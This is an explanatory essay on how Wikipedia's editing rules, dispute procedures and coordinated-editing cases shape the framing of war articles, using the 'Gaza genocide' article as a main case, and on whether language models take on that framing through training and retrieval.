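# How Wikipedia's disputed framing of wars reaches the answers of language models

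## How Wikipedia settles disputes and how models learn from it

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started it in English in January 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts it. Almost anyone can edit it, so people who disagree about a war often disagree about the article on it too. Editors have fought over the articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and Russia's war in Ukraine.

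Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of text that include Wikipedia. Many chatbots also look up Wikipedia pages while answering a question. Some critics of Wikipedia therefore argue that slanted articles lead to slanted answers. Judging that argument requires knowing how a sentence about a war gets into an article and what a model does with it.

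Take an invented example in which Norland's army crossed into Sudmark on 3 May, after Sudmark's artillery had shelled Norland's border towns for months. One editor writes, "The war began when Norland invaded Sudmark." Another prefers, "The war began when Norland responded to months of shelling." Though neither sentence contains a false date or event, they differ in frame, meaning the choice of words, actors, causes and emphasis used to present an event.

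### The three content rules

Neutral point of view is one of three core policies that govern what an article on English Wikipedia may contain. It requires editors to represent all the significant views published in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of what most editors or members of the public believe. A view that dominates the reliable literature gets most of the space, a view with a few prominent adherents gets less, and the view of a tiny minority normally gets none outside an article about that view. Editors cannot set this policy aside by agreeing among themselves.

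Under this rule, editors state uncontested facts directly, in the encyclopedia's own voice. They attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to whoever holds them, and they prefer nonjudgmental words. An article can say "Norland invaded Sudmark" without attribution if reliable sources don't seriously dispute the word "invaded". If nearly every reliable account calls the event an invasion, giving Norland's version equal room would break the rule, because neutrality doesn't mean taking a midpoint between the two governments' positions.

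Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that the material in an article comes from a reliable published source, such as a peer-reviewed journal, a university textbook or a reputable newspaper. The editor who adds or restores a passage is responsible for citing a source that directly supports it. The source may be partisan, because the neutrality requirement applies only to the article. Editors can still agree to leave out verifiable material, and anyone who wants to include a disputed passage must get agreement for it. For example, the article's opening sentence could omit the shelling of Norland's towns even if historians had documented it in great detail.

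The remaining rule, Wikipedia's no original research policy, stops editors from publishing their own conclusions, including those they imply by joining two sourced facts. The policy's example combines the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with the 160 wars fought since its creation. Linking the two facts with "but" implies that the United Nations has failed, while writing "only 160 wars" implies that it has done rather well. An editor may use either version only if a reliable source has already made the connection. Likewise, an editor may present the shelling as the cause of Norland's attack only if a published source does.

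Articles written under the three rules still frame their subjects. The rules require editors to take the frame from sources, but editors choose which sources to use. Two editors who follow all three rules can disagree about which publications are reliable, how common a wording is in them, and which facts belong in the first sentence.

### From an edit to a ruling

Editors settle most disagreements by editing the article. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, in its 2024 wording, any change has presumed consensus until another editor disputes or reverts (undoes) it. For example, one editor might change "invaded" to "responded to months of shelling", and another might revert the change. The first editor should then try a compromise, perhaps "invaded Sudmark after months of cross-border shelling". If that is also reverted, the two should take the matter to the talk page, the article's public discussion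 page. If they keep overriding each other instead, they are in an edit war, which policy forbids even when both explain their changes in the notes that accompany each edit. A 2004 rule also bars any editor from making more than three reverts to a page within 24 hours.

On the talk page, the quality of an argument is supposed to matter more than the number of people who make it. Arguments carry weight if they draw on policy or sources, not if they only express like or dislike of a text. Consensus does not require unanimity and is not decided by vote, although editors often take polls during the discussion.

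Editors who cannot agree can ask others for help. If a dispute involves only two editors, either can request a non-binding third opinion. Larger groups can go to a dispute resolution noticeboard, where a volunteer moderates. Of the noticeboard's 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, 2,134 closed without any result.

The more formal route is a request for comment. An editor posts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, and software lists it on central noticeboards and alerts editors who weren't part of the dispute. Discussion normally runs for 30 days. An uninvolved editor then weighs the arguments against policy and writes a closing statement that records what the participants agreed, if anything. English Wikipedia held more than 7,300 of these discussions over one seven-year period. Many lapsed, some because experienced editors ignored them and others because they had grown too long or bitter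 for anyone to want to close.

When a discussion about changing an article ends without consensus, the earlier text usually stays, though contentious material about living people is often removed. If the article already says "invaded", editors who prefer "responded" need a consensus to change it, while those who want to keep "invaded" only have to prevent that consensus. When a war has committed editors on both sides, which wording came first can therefore matter a good deal. Anyone with a new argument or new sources may reopen the question, although doing so soon after it was settled can count as disruption.

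Wikipedia handles misconduct separately from disputes over content. Administrators, who are volunteers with additional technical powers, can block people for edit warring, for abuse, or for running several accounts to fake support, but they do not decide what an article should say. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that Wales created in December 2003 and that had 15 members in October 2025. Its decisions on behaviour are binding, and it can ban people from a topic or from the site, but it does not settle disputes over content. English Wikipedia therefore has no body that can rule on whether Norland invaded Sudmark, and the committee can only change who takes part in that dispute.

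### Separate editions

These procedures apply only to English Wikipedia. As of December 2026, Wikipedia has 348 active language editions out of 364 created, each with its own editors, articles and rulings. A closing statement on the English article about a war does not apply to the Russian, Hebrew or Arabic article on the same war, and the editors of those articles may never have read it.

Wikipedia's language editions differ in their rules as well as their texts. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for researchers who study the neutrality rule, reports dozens of unique policies, all devised by volunteers, across more than two hundred editions. Eleven editions had an arbitration committee in 2023. In debates over deleting articles, about 20 percent of comments on English Wikipedia cite a policy, compared with fewer than 3 percent on the German and Turkish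 editions.

Even the neutrality rule is worded differently across Wikipedia's language editions. In June 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper published a working group's draft of a baseline standard for all editions (The Signpost, 2026). The group had spent about a year on the problem and consulted younger, smaller Wikipedias. It wanted a short text in simple language that any edition could translate and link to, and it put the draft forward for discussion. For now, "Wikipedia's frame" on a war means the frame of one edition on one date.

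### From article to answer

Developers usually train language models on a snapshot of Wikipedia, a copy of its text from a particular day. If the snapshot contains the sentence "The war began when Norland invaded Sudmark", the text doesn't show whether editors had agreed on that wording after a month of discussion or were reverting one another that same afternoon.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After "The war began when Norland", the model might give "invaded" a probability of 20 percent and "attacked" 15 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The snapshot has "invaded", so the error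 here is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the error. If the model later gave "invaded" 25 percent, the error would fall to about 1.39.

Training on a sentence once usually changes a model little. The effect grows if the model is trained on the sentence again, or on other pages that describe the event in the same words. It also depends on Wikipedia's sampling weight, the share of training text that comes from it, which developers can set higher than its share of the text they collected. Newspapers, forums and government websites also shift the model's predictions about the event, each toward its own wording. Training leaves the model with a set of tendencies rather than a library of articles, although it can recite passages it was trained on many times.

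Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model answers, including its tone on disputed politics. Developers give the model examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Before post-training, a model asked "How did the war between Norland and Sudmark begin?" might simply continue with something close to the encyclopedia's sentence. Afterwards, it might answer that most accounts describe an invasion and that Norland's government describes a response to shelling, or it might still write "invaded" in a more polite answer. The result depends largely on whether the people judging the answers paid attention to the verb.

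In retrieval, a search program finds pages relevant to a question and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The model's parameters don't change. If Wikipedia's editors replaced "invaded" last week and the search returns the article, the model has the new wording in its input and the old wording in its training data. The search may just as well return a news report or a page from Norland's foreign ministry, which would give the model a different frame.

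### The inheritance argument

Inheritance here means that a model uses a frame in its answers because it was trained on Wikipedia text with that frame or looked that text up. A model that would have written "invaded" after training on newspapers alone has not inherited that frame from Wikipedia, even if its answer closely resembles the article.

For training, the argument has four premises:

1. The encyclopedia's text on a war carries a frame.
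2. That text counts in training for more than its length.
3. Training on framed text moves a model's answers towards that frame.
4. Later training and retrieval do not remove it.

Therefore the model's answers about the war carry the encyclopedia's frame.

Any one of these four premises can fail while the others hold. The first is plausible because every account of a war has to choose some words over others, but the argument also needs the article's frame to be reasonably stable and to differ from the one in the rest of the training text. If an article switches between "invaded" and "responded" across snapshots or language editions, there may be no single frame for a model to learn. If it only repeats the press's common wording, it may add nothing to what the model learns from other text.

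The premise about weight fails if developers sample Wikipedia no more heavily than other text, leaving a few encyclopedia articles far outnumbered by news stories. The premise about movement fails if a model learns dates and names from an article but takes its vocabulary from elsewhere. Its "moves towards" is also weaker than the "carry" of the conclusion, since training could make "invaded" measurably more probable without changing any answer that a user sees. The last premise fails if post-training teaches the model to attribute contested words, or if the model looks up pages that use another frame and follows them.

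Retrieval can also support the critics' claim that Wikipedia's framing reaches users. When the search returns the Wikipedia article itself, the answer can adopt the article's framing even if the critics' assumptions about training are all false. Removing every Wikipedia article from the training data would therefore not solve the problem.

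## Framing, factual error and neutrality

People who call a Wikipedia article on a war biased may mean that a fact in it is wrong, that something is missing, that its tone is hostile, or that it arranges true facts to favour one side. Editors would have to fix each problem differently, and a language model could pick up one without the others. The argument that language models inherit Wikipedia's framing therefore needs a definition that distinguishes framing from the other complaints.

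### What counts as a frame

The usual definition of framing comes from research on political news. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge the people involved or what to do about it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. A writer can make a detail salient by placing it early, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol.

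One of Entman's examples was the cold war frame in American news. Reporters presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and treated American support for the other side as the solution. Many frames contain only one or two of these elements, and many sentences, such as "The border is 310 kilometres long", contain none. "Norland invaded Sudmark" identifies a cause and also conveys a judgement, because most readers assume an invasion is wrong unless they learn otherwise.

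Frames exist in texts, in the minds of writers and readers, and in the wider culture. The inheritance argument concerns the frames in texts, because models train on text. Finding a frame in an article doesn't prove that it influenced anyone, and a reader with firm views may not notice it.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment that separates frame from fact. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also saves 200 on average. About 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by their deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22 percent chose it. Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400,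 so the wording alone moved the result by 50 percentage points.

Wikipedia has a comparable case from the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005. A new article on the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank first called it a "security fence". Later that day, it also contained the phrase "apartheid wall". Both terms referred to the same barrier, with the same route, builder and checkpoints. "Security fence" implies that the problem is attacks on Israelis and that the barrier's purpose is protection. "Apartheid wall" implies that the problem is the separation of Palestinians and that Israel is to blame, and it invites a comparison with white rule in South Africa.

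The definition mostly fits this case. The barrier is a fence along most of its route and a concrete wall elsewhere, so "fence" and "wall" are each accurate for part of it. "Apartheid" is harder to classify because it also names a crime in international law, and someone who uses it in that sense is making a claim that evidence could support or undermine. A few loaded words therefore both frame the known facts and assert another, which makes arguments about them worse.

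### Errors, omissions, tone and slant

Grammar can change a frame without any loaded words. Here are two invented sentences about an air strike:

- "Norland's air force killed nine people at a market in a strike on Tuesday."
- "Nine people at a market died on Tuesday in a strike by Norland's air force."

Both sentences give the same attacker, death toll, place and day. The one in which Norland's air force "killed" nine people is about what Norland did, while the one in which nine people "died" is about what happened to them and mentions the attacker last.

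Changing "nine" to "nineteen" in either sentence would introduce a factual error without changing the framing. Factual errors and disputed framing can occur together, since an inflated death toll makes the attacker look worse, but correcting the toll does not change the framing.

Omitting "by Norland's air force" from the sentence about the nine people would leave everything else true, but readers would no longer know who was responsible. Entman pointed out that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Every text leaves out nearly everything, though, and most omissions, such as dropping the name of the market, don't alter the frame. An omission alters the frame when the missing detail would have supported a different problem, cause, judgement or remedy.

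Negative sentiment is a matter of tone. "A horrifying blast tore through a crowded market" is more negative than either original sentence but blames nobody. "Norland restored order in the border district" sounds positive but is heavily framed. Entman criticised researchers who simply add up positive and negative statements, because the total doesn't show which statements readers will notice or how they fit together. The same objection applies to any study that scores war articles by the emotional tone of their words.

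Political slant is a pattern of framing that favours the same side across many sentences or articles. Either sentence about the market could appear in an even-handed article. But if editors wrote "Norland's air force killed" after every Norland strike and "people died" after every Sudmark strike, the article would slant against Norland, even though no single sentence would be at fault. Critics who quote one bad sentence therefore haven't shown slant, because that requires comparing cases.

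### Three baselines for bias

A biased frame departs from some standard. Every sentence about the market is framed, so a critic has to find that standard elsewhere. People also disagree about who has the authority to set it. *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), an essay from the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that the Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 guidance for researchers covered how to interpret findings on neutrality as well as how to gather them. In arguments about war articles, people mostly use one of three standards, often without saying which.

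Wikipedia's neutrality policy sets its baseline, which is that articles should represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The main advantage is that volunteers judge what experts have published about a war rather than the war itself, and other people can check their work. The policy also prevents a few vocal dissenters from getting half the article.

This baseline fails when the sources all omit the same view. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to Entman, American political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage then offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. An article that represented views in exact proportion to that coverage would also have omitted negotiation, but it would have been neutral by Wikipedia's standard.

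Many readers who ask for balance have in mind a baseline of equal distance between the parties. This baseline works best early in a war, when most information comes from the two armies and there is little independent evidence. A writer who reports both accounts without choosing will then make fewer mistakes than one who guesses. People on both sides can accept the result, and nobody can bias it by deciding which journals count as reliable.

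Governments usually deny atrocities, even well-documented ones. Suppose reporters counted nine bodies at the market and Norland says that nobody died. The midpoint is four or five, a figure that nobody believes. If Sudmark then claimed 29 dead, the midpoint between the two governments' claims would be 14 or 15, with no new evidence. Printing both claims side by side avoids these absurd figures but presents the death toll as an open question when it isn't. A language model makes the same mistake if it gives both governments equal room regardless of the evidence.

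The findings of courts and international bodies are a third baseline, suited to words that name crimes. Judges work from a fixed definition, hear both sides and publish their reasons, which most newspapers and encyclopedia editors cannot match. But courts are slow, and many cases never reach them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, first held a state liable for genocide in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. No international court has tried the Armenian genocide of 1915, which took place decades before the Genocide Convention. A writer who required such a judgment before using the word "genocide" could not apply it to the Armenian case, even though historians largely agree that it fits.

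### The "Gaza genocide" article

English Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" is a hard case because the three baselines lead to different opening sentences. Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed at least 1,139 people, and Israel responded with a bombing campaign and an invasion of Gaza. By November 2026 the recorded death toll in Gaza was at least 74,700. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Because the definition requires intent, people who agree about the deaths can still disagree about whether they amount to genocide. Israel denies any such intent and says its aims have been to destroy Hamas and free hostages.

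The word "genocide" also performs all four of Entman's framing functions. It defines the problem as the destruction of a people rather than a war with very heavy civilian losses. It attributes the deaths to Israel's intent and condemns them as one of the gravest crimes. It implies a remedy, because the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide.

An editor created the Wikipedia article *Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza* on 29 December 2023. An early version began by stating that Israel "has been accused of" genocide, without naming an accuser in that sentence. On 3 May 2024, editors opened a discussion about renaming the article, partly because the war had continued well beyond 2023. The options were "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". After more than two months, editors chose "Gaza genocide". According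 to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article "Gaza Genocide"* (2024), supporters of that title had argued that the sources showed a scholarly consensus.

Critics took the new title as a verdict. Ghermezian (2024), in *Wikipedia Editors Vote to Accuse Israel of Genocide During Ongoing Hamas War*, wrote that the entry "now outwardly accuses Israel". The criticism has some merit, because a short title has no room to attribute the claim to a source. Other titles can raise the same problem, but few contain a word with such a strict legal definition.

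Editors next debated whether to add Gaza to Wikipedia's "List of genocides". Until April 2024, an event qualified if significant scholarship recognised it as a genocide in line with the legal definition in the Genocide Convention. That month, three months before the debate about Gaza began, editors removed the reference to the convention, leaving scholarly recognition as the test. One editor later complained of a "moving target".

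That debate, a request for comment, ran from July to September 2024. Opponents argued that the charge was too widely disputed to state in Wikipedia's own voice, especially before the ICJ had ruled. Supporters replied that the list already included contested cases such as Darfur and the Rohingya. The editor who closed the discussion found a consensus for inclusion and rejected the idea that the United Nations or the courts decide what is a genocide. "This is Wikipedia, where we follow the scholarly sources," the editor wrote, as quoted in Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Add "Gaza Genocide" to "List of Genocides" Article* (2024).

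This approach weighs views by their support in reliable sources, and treats scholars as the sources that count. Editors who disliked the result told Jewish Journal that the survey of academic opinion behind it was weak. It included a sociologist's newspaper column and an interview an international relations professor gave to Turkish state media. One editor called the survey "somewhat of a numbers game", because the side with more people searching will find more sources. Another thought the discussion was closed in line with normal practice, but that the sourcing was too weak for an unattributed statement. The new list entry did attribute the charge, though, to experts, governments, UN agencies and other organisations.

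A year later, the article still attributed the charge of genocide to others in its opening. A copy posted on 22 August 2025, *Wikipedia entry on "Gaza Genocide"* (2025), begins by reporting that, according to a UN special committee, Amnesty International, B'Tselem and others, Israel is committing genocide. Nine days later the International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution to the same effect. Critics pointed out that only 129 of its roughly 500 members had voted, which its president called typical turnout. On 16 September a UN commission of inquiry also concluded that Israel was committing genocide. By early November the article stated the charge in Wikipedia's own voice.

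Jimmy Wales objected on the talk page of Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article on 2 November 2025, in a statement quoted in a draft for The Signpost. Writing in a personal capacity, he argued that the charge of genocide was "highly contested" and that stating it without attribution broke the neutrality policy, which editors cannot override by consensus. He wanted the article to report conduct and casualties separately from the legal label. His proposed opening, reported in Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias*, stated that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had both made and rejected the charge.

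Many editors were unimpressed. One replied that the wording had come from dozens of hours of discussion and numerous requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give the partisan opinions of governments and commentators the same weight as those of the UN and human rights scholars. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." He added that governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue and that Wikipedia's job was "not to take sides".

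Both sides were appealing to the same policy, and they disagreed mainly about whose views to count. Suppose 32 of 40 scholars who have studied a war call it genocide, and 15 of 60 governments do. Among the scholars, the share is 80 percent, so an editor might reasonably state the charge as fact. If governments count too, the share falls to 47 percent, and the editor would have to attribute the charge to those who make it. Wales included governments, which brought the policy much closer to keeping an equal distance from the parties.

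The editors interpret the policy better on government denials, because it measures a view's prominence in reliable published sources, and a government's denial is mainly evidence of what that government says. Wales has a stronger case when he asks how much disagreement makes a claim contested. Some academics do reject the charge, including the historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf. The policy requires attribution when reliable sources seriously dispute a claim, but it doesn't specify how many dissenting scholars make a dispute serious.

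Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, made a simpler objection on 4 November. Sanger wrote that the article took "one side in an ongoing dispute", and noted that Israel's government describes the same events as a legitimate military campaign against Hamas. This is equal distance in its plainest form. (Editors banned Sanger from the site in 2026 for canvassing, or recruiting people to sway a discussion, as The Signpost reported. That was a ruling on conduct and settles nothing about the article.)

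On 15 December 2025, 43 organisations urged the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees and Wikipedia's editors to reject both founders' interventions. The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, published their letter as *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), though its copy lists 44 signatories. The organisations relied on scholars and on the findings of international bodies and human rights groups, two of them Israeli. These sources are impressive, but they don't all make the same finding. Human Rights Watch, for example, found the crime against humanity of extermination and "acts of genocide".

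The signatories also pointed out that Wales had received a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University and had described himself as a strong supporter of Israel. Neither fact bears on whether the sentence follows the policy, though both might be reasons for Wales to stay out of the discussion. The letter's best argument is that a "both sides" approach could equally legitimise denial of the Holocaust or the Armenian genocide. This is a sound objection to treating neutrality as the midpoint between two sides, but it is less fair to Wales, who argued that the charge is in serious dispute now, which nobody can say of the Holocaust.

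As of late 2026, the article's first sentence still defines the Gaza genocide, in Wikipedia's own voice, as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. Most of the opening paragraph describes killings, starvation, the blockade, forced displacement and the destruction of infrastructure. Only its last sentence lists the UN bodies, scholars, human rights groups and governments that recognise these events as genocide. Israel's denial appears several paragraphs later, beside a statement that scholars increasingly agree on the charge, although some academics and countries challenge it.

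An editor who weighs views by their share of the scholarship can defend that opening, but someone who wants equal distance between the parties cannot accept it. For anyone who relies on official findings, the answer depends on which institution they trust, because the UN commission has reached its conclusion, while South Africa's case against Israel at the ICJ, filed in December 2023, will probably run until at least 2029.

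These changes also affect what a language model can learn from the article. A snapshot from early 2024 contains an accusation with no named accuser, and one from August 2025 contains a charge by named organisations. The current wording was in place by 4 November 2025, when Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) quoted it, and it was there again a year later. A developer who trained a model on all three versions would have given it three frames for the same war, under two titles.

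## Edit wars, coordinated editing and arbitration

The version of a war article that a developer copies into a snapshot depends partly on who could still edit the page that day. No body on English Wikipedia can rule on the right wording, so administrators and arbitrators restrict edit warring and the editors who engage in it, which affects whose text survives.

### How an edit war ends

On articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict, each editor is limited to one revert in 24 hours instead of the usual three. The stricter limit shortens edit wars, but the larger group can still win them. Suppose an article begins "Norland invaded Sudmark". Three editors want to keep that wording, and two prefer "Norland responded to months of shelling". One of the two makes the change. The three can undo it three times that day and the two can restore it only twice, so the day ends with "invaded" after five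 reverts. Under the usual limit, the same five editors would need thirteen reverts to reach the same result.

Administrators can step in before anyone reaches the revert limit, and they sometimes treat editors who take turns reverting as a team. Even so, the limit applies to each account, so someone who secretly runs a second account (a sockpuppet) or persuades a friend to join in gains another revert a day, as well as another voice on the talk page.

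An administrator can also stop an edit war by protecting the page. Under full protection, only administrators can edit, and they normally lock whichever version they find.

A lighter form, extended confirmed protection, allows edits only from accounts with at least 500 edits and 30 days on the site. English Wikipedia applies this rule to the whole Arab–Israeli topic, so a newcomer can ask for a change on the talk page but can't make it. The Arbitration Committee introduced the rule in 2015, although The Times of Israel described it as new in 2025 in *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The rule keeps out most people sent by a newspaper or a campaign group. It also gives more influence to the editors already there, whatever their views. A determined recruit can still qualify in a month by making about 17 trivial edits a day to articles on other subjects.

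A topic ban bars an editor from editing any page about a subject, or any passage about it elsewhere, and from discussing it on talk pages. A site ban bars the editor from all of Wikipedia. Administrators can also impose topic bans in areas that the Arbitration Committee has designated as contentious. Most bans have no end date, but editors can appeal, often after a year.

In January 2025 the committee added a milder penalty, the balanced editing restriction. As Bri (2025) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, an editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in the conflict area over any 30-day period. The count covers articles, drafts and the talk pages of both, so someone who makes 90 such edits in that period can make 30 about the conflict. The aim is to stop people from spending all their time on one dispute. But the restriction counts every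 edit equally, whether it rewrites the opening of the article "Zionism" or moves a comma, and an editor can make room for more edits about the conflict by correcting spelling in articles about football.

None of these measures removes text that is already in an article. Editors may undo anything a banned person adds in violation of the ban, but what that person wrote before the ban is treated like any other text. If it has been there for a while, changing it may require a new consensus.

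### Five cases on one conflict

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee has heard five cases on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, though some news reports count four. Its draft decision *Palestine-Israel articles 4/Proposed decision* (2019) lists three earlier cases.

The first case, in 2008, followed bitter disputes over the Second Intifada and related articles. It set rules of conduct for the area and let administrators ban people from it. The second, in 2009, was titled "West Bank - Judea and Samaria", after two rival names for the same territory. It ended in topic bans, though not all were permanent. In December 2010 one of the banned editors asked the committee to lift their ban, and it agreed, as The Signpost reported. The third case, in 2015, produced the rule of 500 edits and 30 days. By the fourth, in 2019, there were so many restrictions that editors said they were confused about which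 ones applied, and the committee began tidying them.

The fifth case opened in late 2024. In evidence, editors described factions divided by viewpoint and discussions that one side reopened until the other gave up. According to Bri (2024), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, one analysis of 12 threads on the "Zionism" talk page between June and October 2024 presented them as a "microcosm" of the whole topic area. The committee was also considering a large amount of private evidence in a separate proceeding.

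The committee closed the fifth case in January 2025 with topic bans for eight editors, six of them broadly pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. Arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor from the site outright, but a majority then gave that editor a suspended ban, which the committee can quickly enforce if there is more trouble.

Accounts of the reasons for the bans differ. Pirate Wires (2025), an American technology publication that had investigated about 40 pro-Palestinian editors, reported that the committee had banned six people "who engaged in coordinated editing". The Times of Israel listed offences including overriding other people's revisions, closing a debate unilaterally, making personal insults and misrepresenting sources. It added that the bans implied no judgement on content. The difference matters because people often cite these bans as official confirmation of a pro-Palestinian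 conspiracy, but two editors can both break the rules on reverting in favour of the same side without ever having communicated privately.

In January 2026 the committee also voted 7–5 to impose a site-wide ban on an editor who had repeatedly broken a topic ban, and in April it voted 12–0 to ban another, JNS reported. The two had made more than 110,000 edits between them.

### Campaigns organised outside Wikipedia

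People have campaigned on behalf of both sides to influence these articles. In 2008 The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian website, published emails from the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America (CAMERA), a pro-Israel media watchdog. The emails proposed that volunteers edit unrelated subjects until other editors elected them as administrators, so that they could then use their powers to support pro-Israel editors and suppress pro-Palestinian ones. At least five people received lifetime bans.

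Two years later the Yesha Council, which represents Israeli settlements, and a group called My Israel openly ran a course on editing Wikipedia from a Zionist point of view. The council's director, Naftali Bennett, who later became prime minister, said, "We just want to show the other side." The chairman of a Palestinian journalists' association responded by urging Palestinian institutions to make the articles more favourable to their own side. Teaching people to edit isn't misconduct, and many universities and museums do it, but it becomes a problem if the students act as a bloc in discussions or ignore sources that don't suit them.

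Some campaigns involved only one person. In 2013 Wikipedia editors banned the online communications editor of NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel group, from editing on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He had concealed where he worked, used a second account, and made hundreds of edits to articles on human rights organisations, including several organisations that NGO Monitor opposed.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee documented a pro-Israel campaign that began around October 2023. In a noticeboard post of 20 January 2024, it described "an ongoing effort by one or more banned editors" to recruit people for discussions and have others make edits for them. The 15 targets it listed included proposals to delete the articles "Genocide against Palestinians" and "Nakba denial", and a request for comment on mentioning sexual violence in the opening of the article on the Gaza war. The committee banned three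 editors indefinitely. It relied on private reports and a tool that lets trusted users compare accounts' technical data, and concluded only that the three had "most likely" taken part.

The best-documented pro-Palestinian campaign took place on the Discord server of Tech for Palestine, a coalition of technology workers. Members of its Wikipedia channel listed pages to edit, requested specific changes and shared instructional videos. By one conservative estimate, the group made 260 edits to 114 articles.

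In December 2024 the committee banned two editors indefinitely and restricted three others over canvassing and other misconduct outside the site, as The Jerusalem Post reported. In April 2025 it banned two more people from Wikipedia. By then it had reviewed a 244-page dossier on the Discord channel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). Some editors complained that the committee had been slow to act.

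The evidence of the CAMERA and Discord campaigns came from leaked emails and chat logs, and in the 2024 case from account data and private reports. All of it showed communication, or at least a technical connection, between editors outside the public talk pages, not merely that they agreed with one another.

### The Anti-Defamation League's 30 editors

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried to show, mostly from public edit histories, that editors were coordinating. The ADL was not a neutral party, since Wikipedia's editors had ruled in 2024 that it was an unreliable source on the conflict. In its March 2025 report, *Editing for Hate*, it did not identify a central organiser but claimed "clear evidence" that at least 30 editors were working together to add anti-Israel and antisemitic material.

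The ADL compared these 30 editors with three groups of the same size: the most active editors of the main article on the Gaza war, the most active editors of the article on China–United States relations, and a random selection from Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors. It counted talk page messages in which one member of a group mentioned another, and edits that members made to the same page within an hour of each other.

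| Group of 30 | Messages mentioning another member, 12 months | Edits within an hour of another member, 10 years | Edits within an hour of another member, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected editors | 1,012 | 71,855 | 19,605 |
| Gaza war article | 234 | 45,925 | 16,063 |
| China–US relations article | 36 | 4,961 | 815 |
| Random active editors | 6 | 486 | 42 |

The suspected editors have the highest figure in every column. Against the random group the gap is enormous, but that comparison is nearly worthless. Thirty people scattered across an encyclopedia of millions of articles have little reason to meet. The editors of the Gaza war article are a much better comparison, and against them the suspects' lead is about 4.3 to 1 in messages, 1.6 to 1 in close edits over ten years and 1.2 to 1 in the most recent year. (The ADL's text gives the war editors the lead in that last year, which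 contradicts its own totals. Its summary also refers to as much as 18 times more communication, while the figures in the body range from four times to 168.)

By the ADL's count, the suspects were also more than twice as active overall, which by itself increases coincidences. If everyone in a group edits the same pages twice as often, at unrelated times, the number of edits that fall close together can rise as much as fourfold. The suspects' figure was only 1.6 times that of the war editors over ten years, so each of their edits was less likely than a war editor's to fall within an hour of a fellow member's. The messages are harder to explain by activity alone, though a similar calculation would also allow a gap of about four to one.

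The way the ADL chose its suspects is also a problem. It identified them by calculating the minimum time between edits on pages about Israel, Jews and the Palestinians. It then cited the short time between their edits as a sign of coordination, reporting an average gap a tenth as long as that of the war editors. But a group selected this way will have short gaps whether or not its members coordinate. A fairer test would have identified suspects by some other means, such as the chat logs, and then checked whether their timing was unusual.

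Ordinary features of the site also bring editors to the same article. Anyone can add an article to a watchlist that shows recent changes, so ten strangers who follow "Hamas" may all see an edit within minutes. Some will approve of it and others will undo it, but both responses count as editing within an hour, so the measure can't distinguish allies from opponents. Likewise, a message that mentions another editor may be a plan, a compliment or a complaint. Wikipedia tells people to hold these discussions on talk pages, and the ADL acknowledged that the site encourages public deliberation.

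The ADL's evidence was stronger when it quoted particular edits. One removed citations to peer-reviewed studies of suicide attacks from the article "Palestinian political violence". Another, in the Gaza war article, deleted references to reports of widespread sexual violence during the October 7 attack. A third, in "Hamas", moved the statement that several governments designate the organisation as terrorist from the start of the second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. This last edit is a change of frame in Entman's sense, because the statement stayed in the article but became less salient. The quoted edits give good reason to think that the suspects' edits sometimes favoured one side, but showing slant across the whole topic area would also require knowing how often editors cut or demoted comparable material about Israeli conduct.

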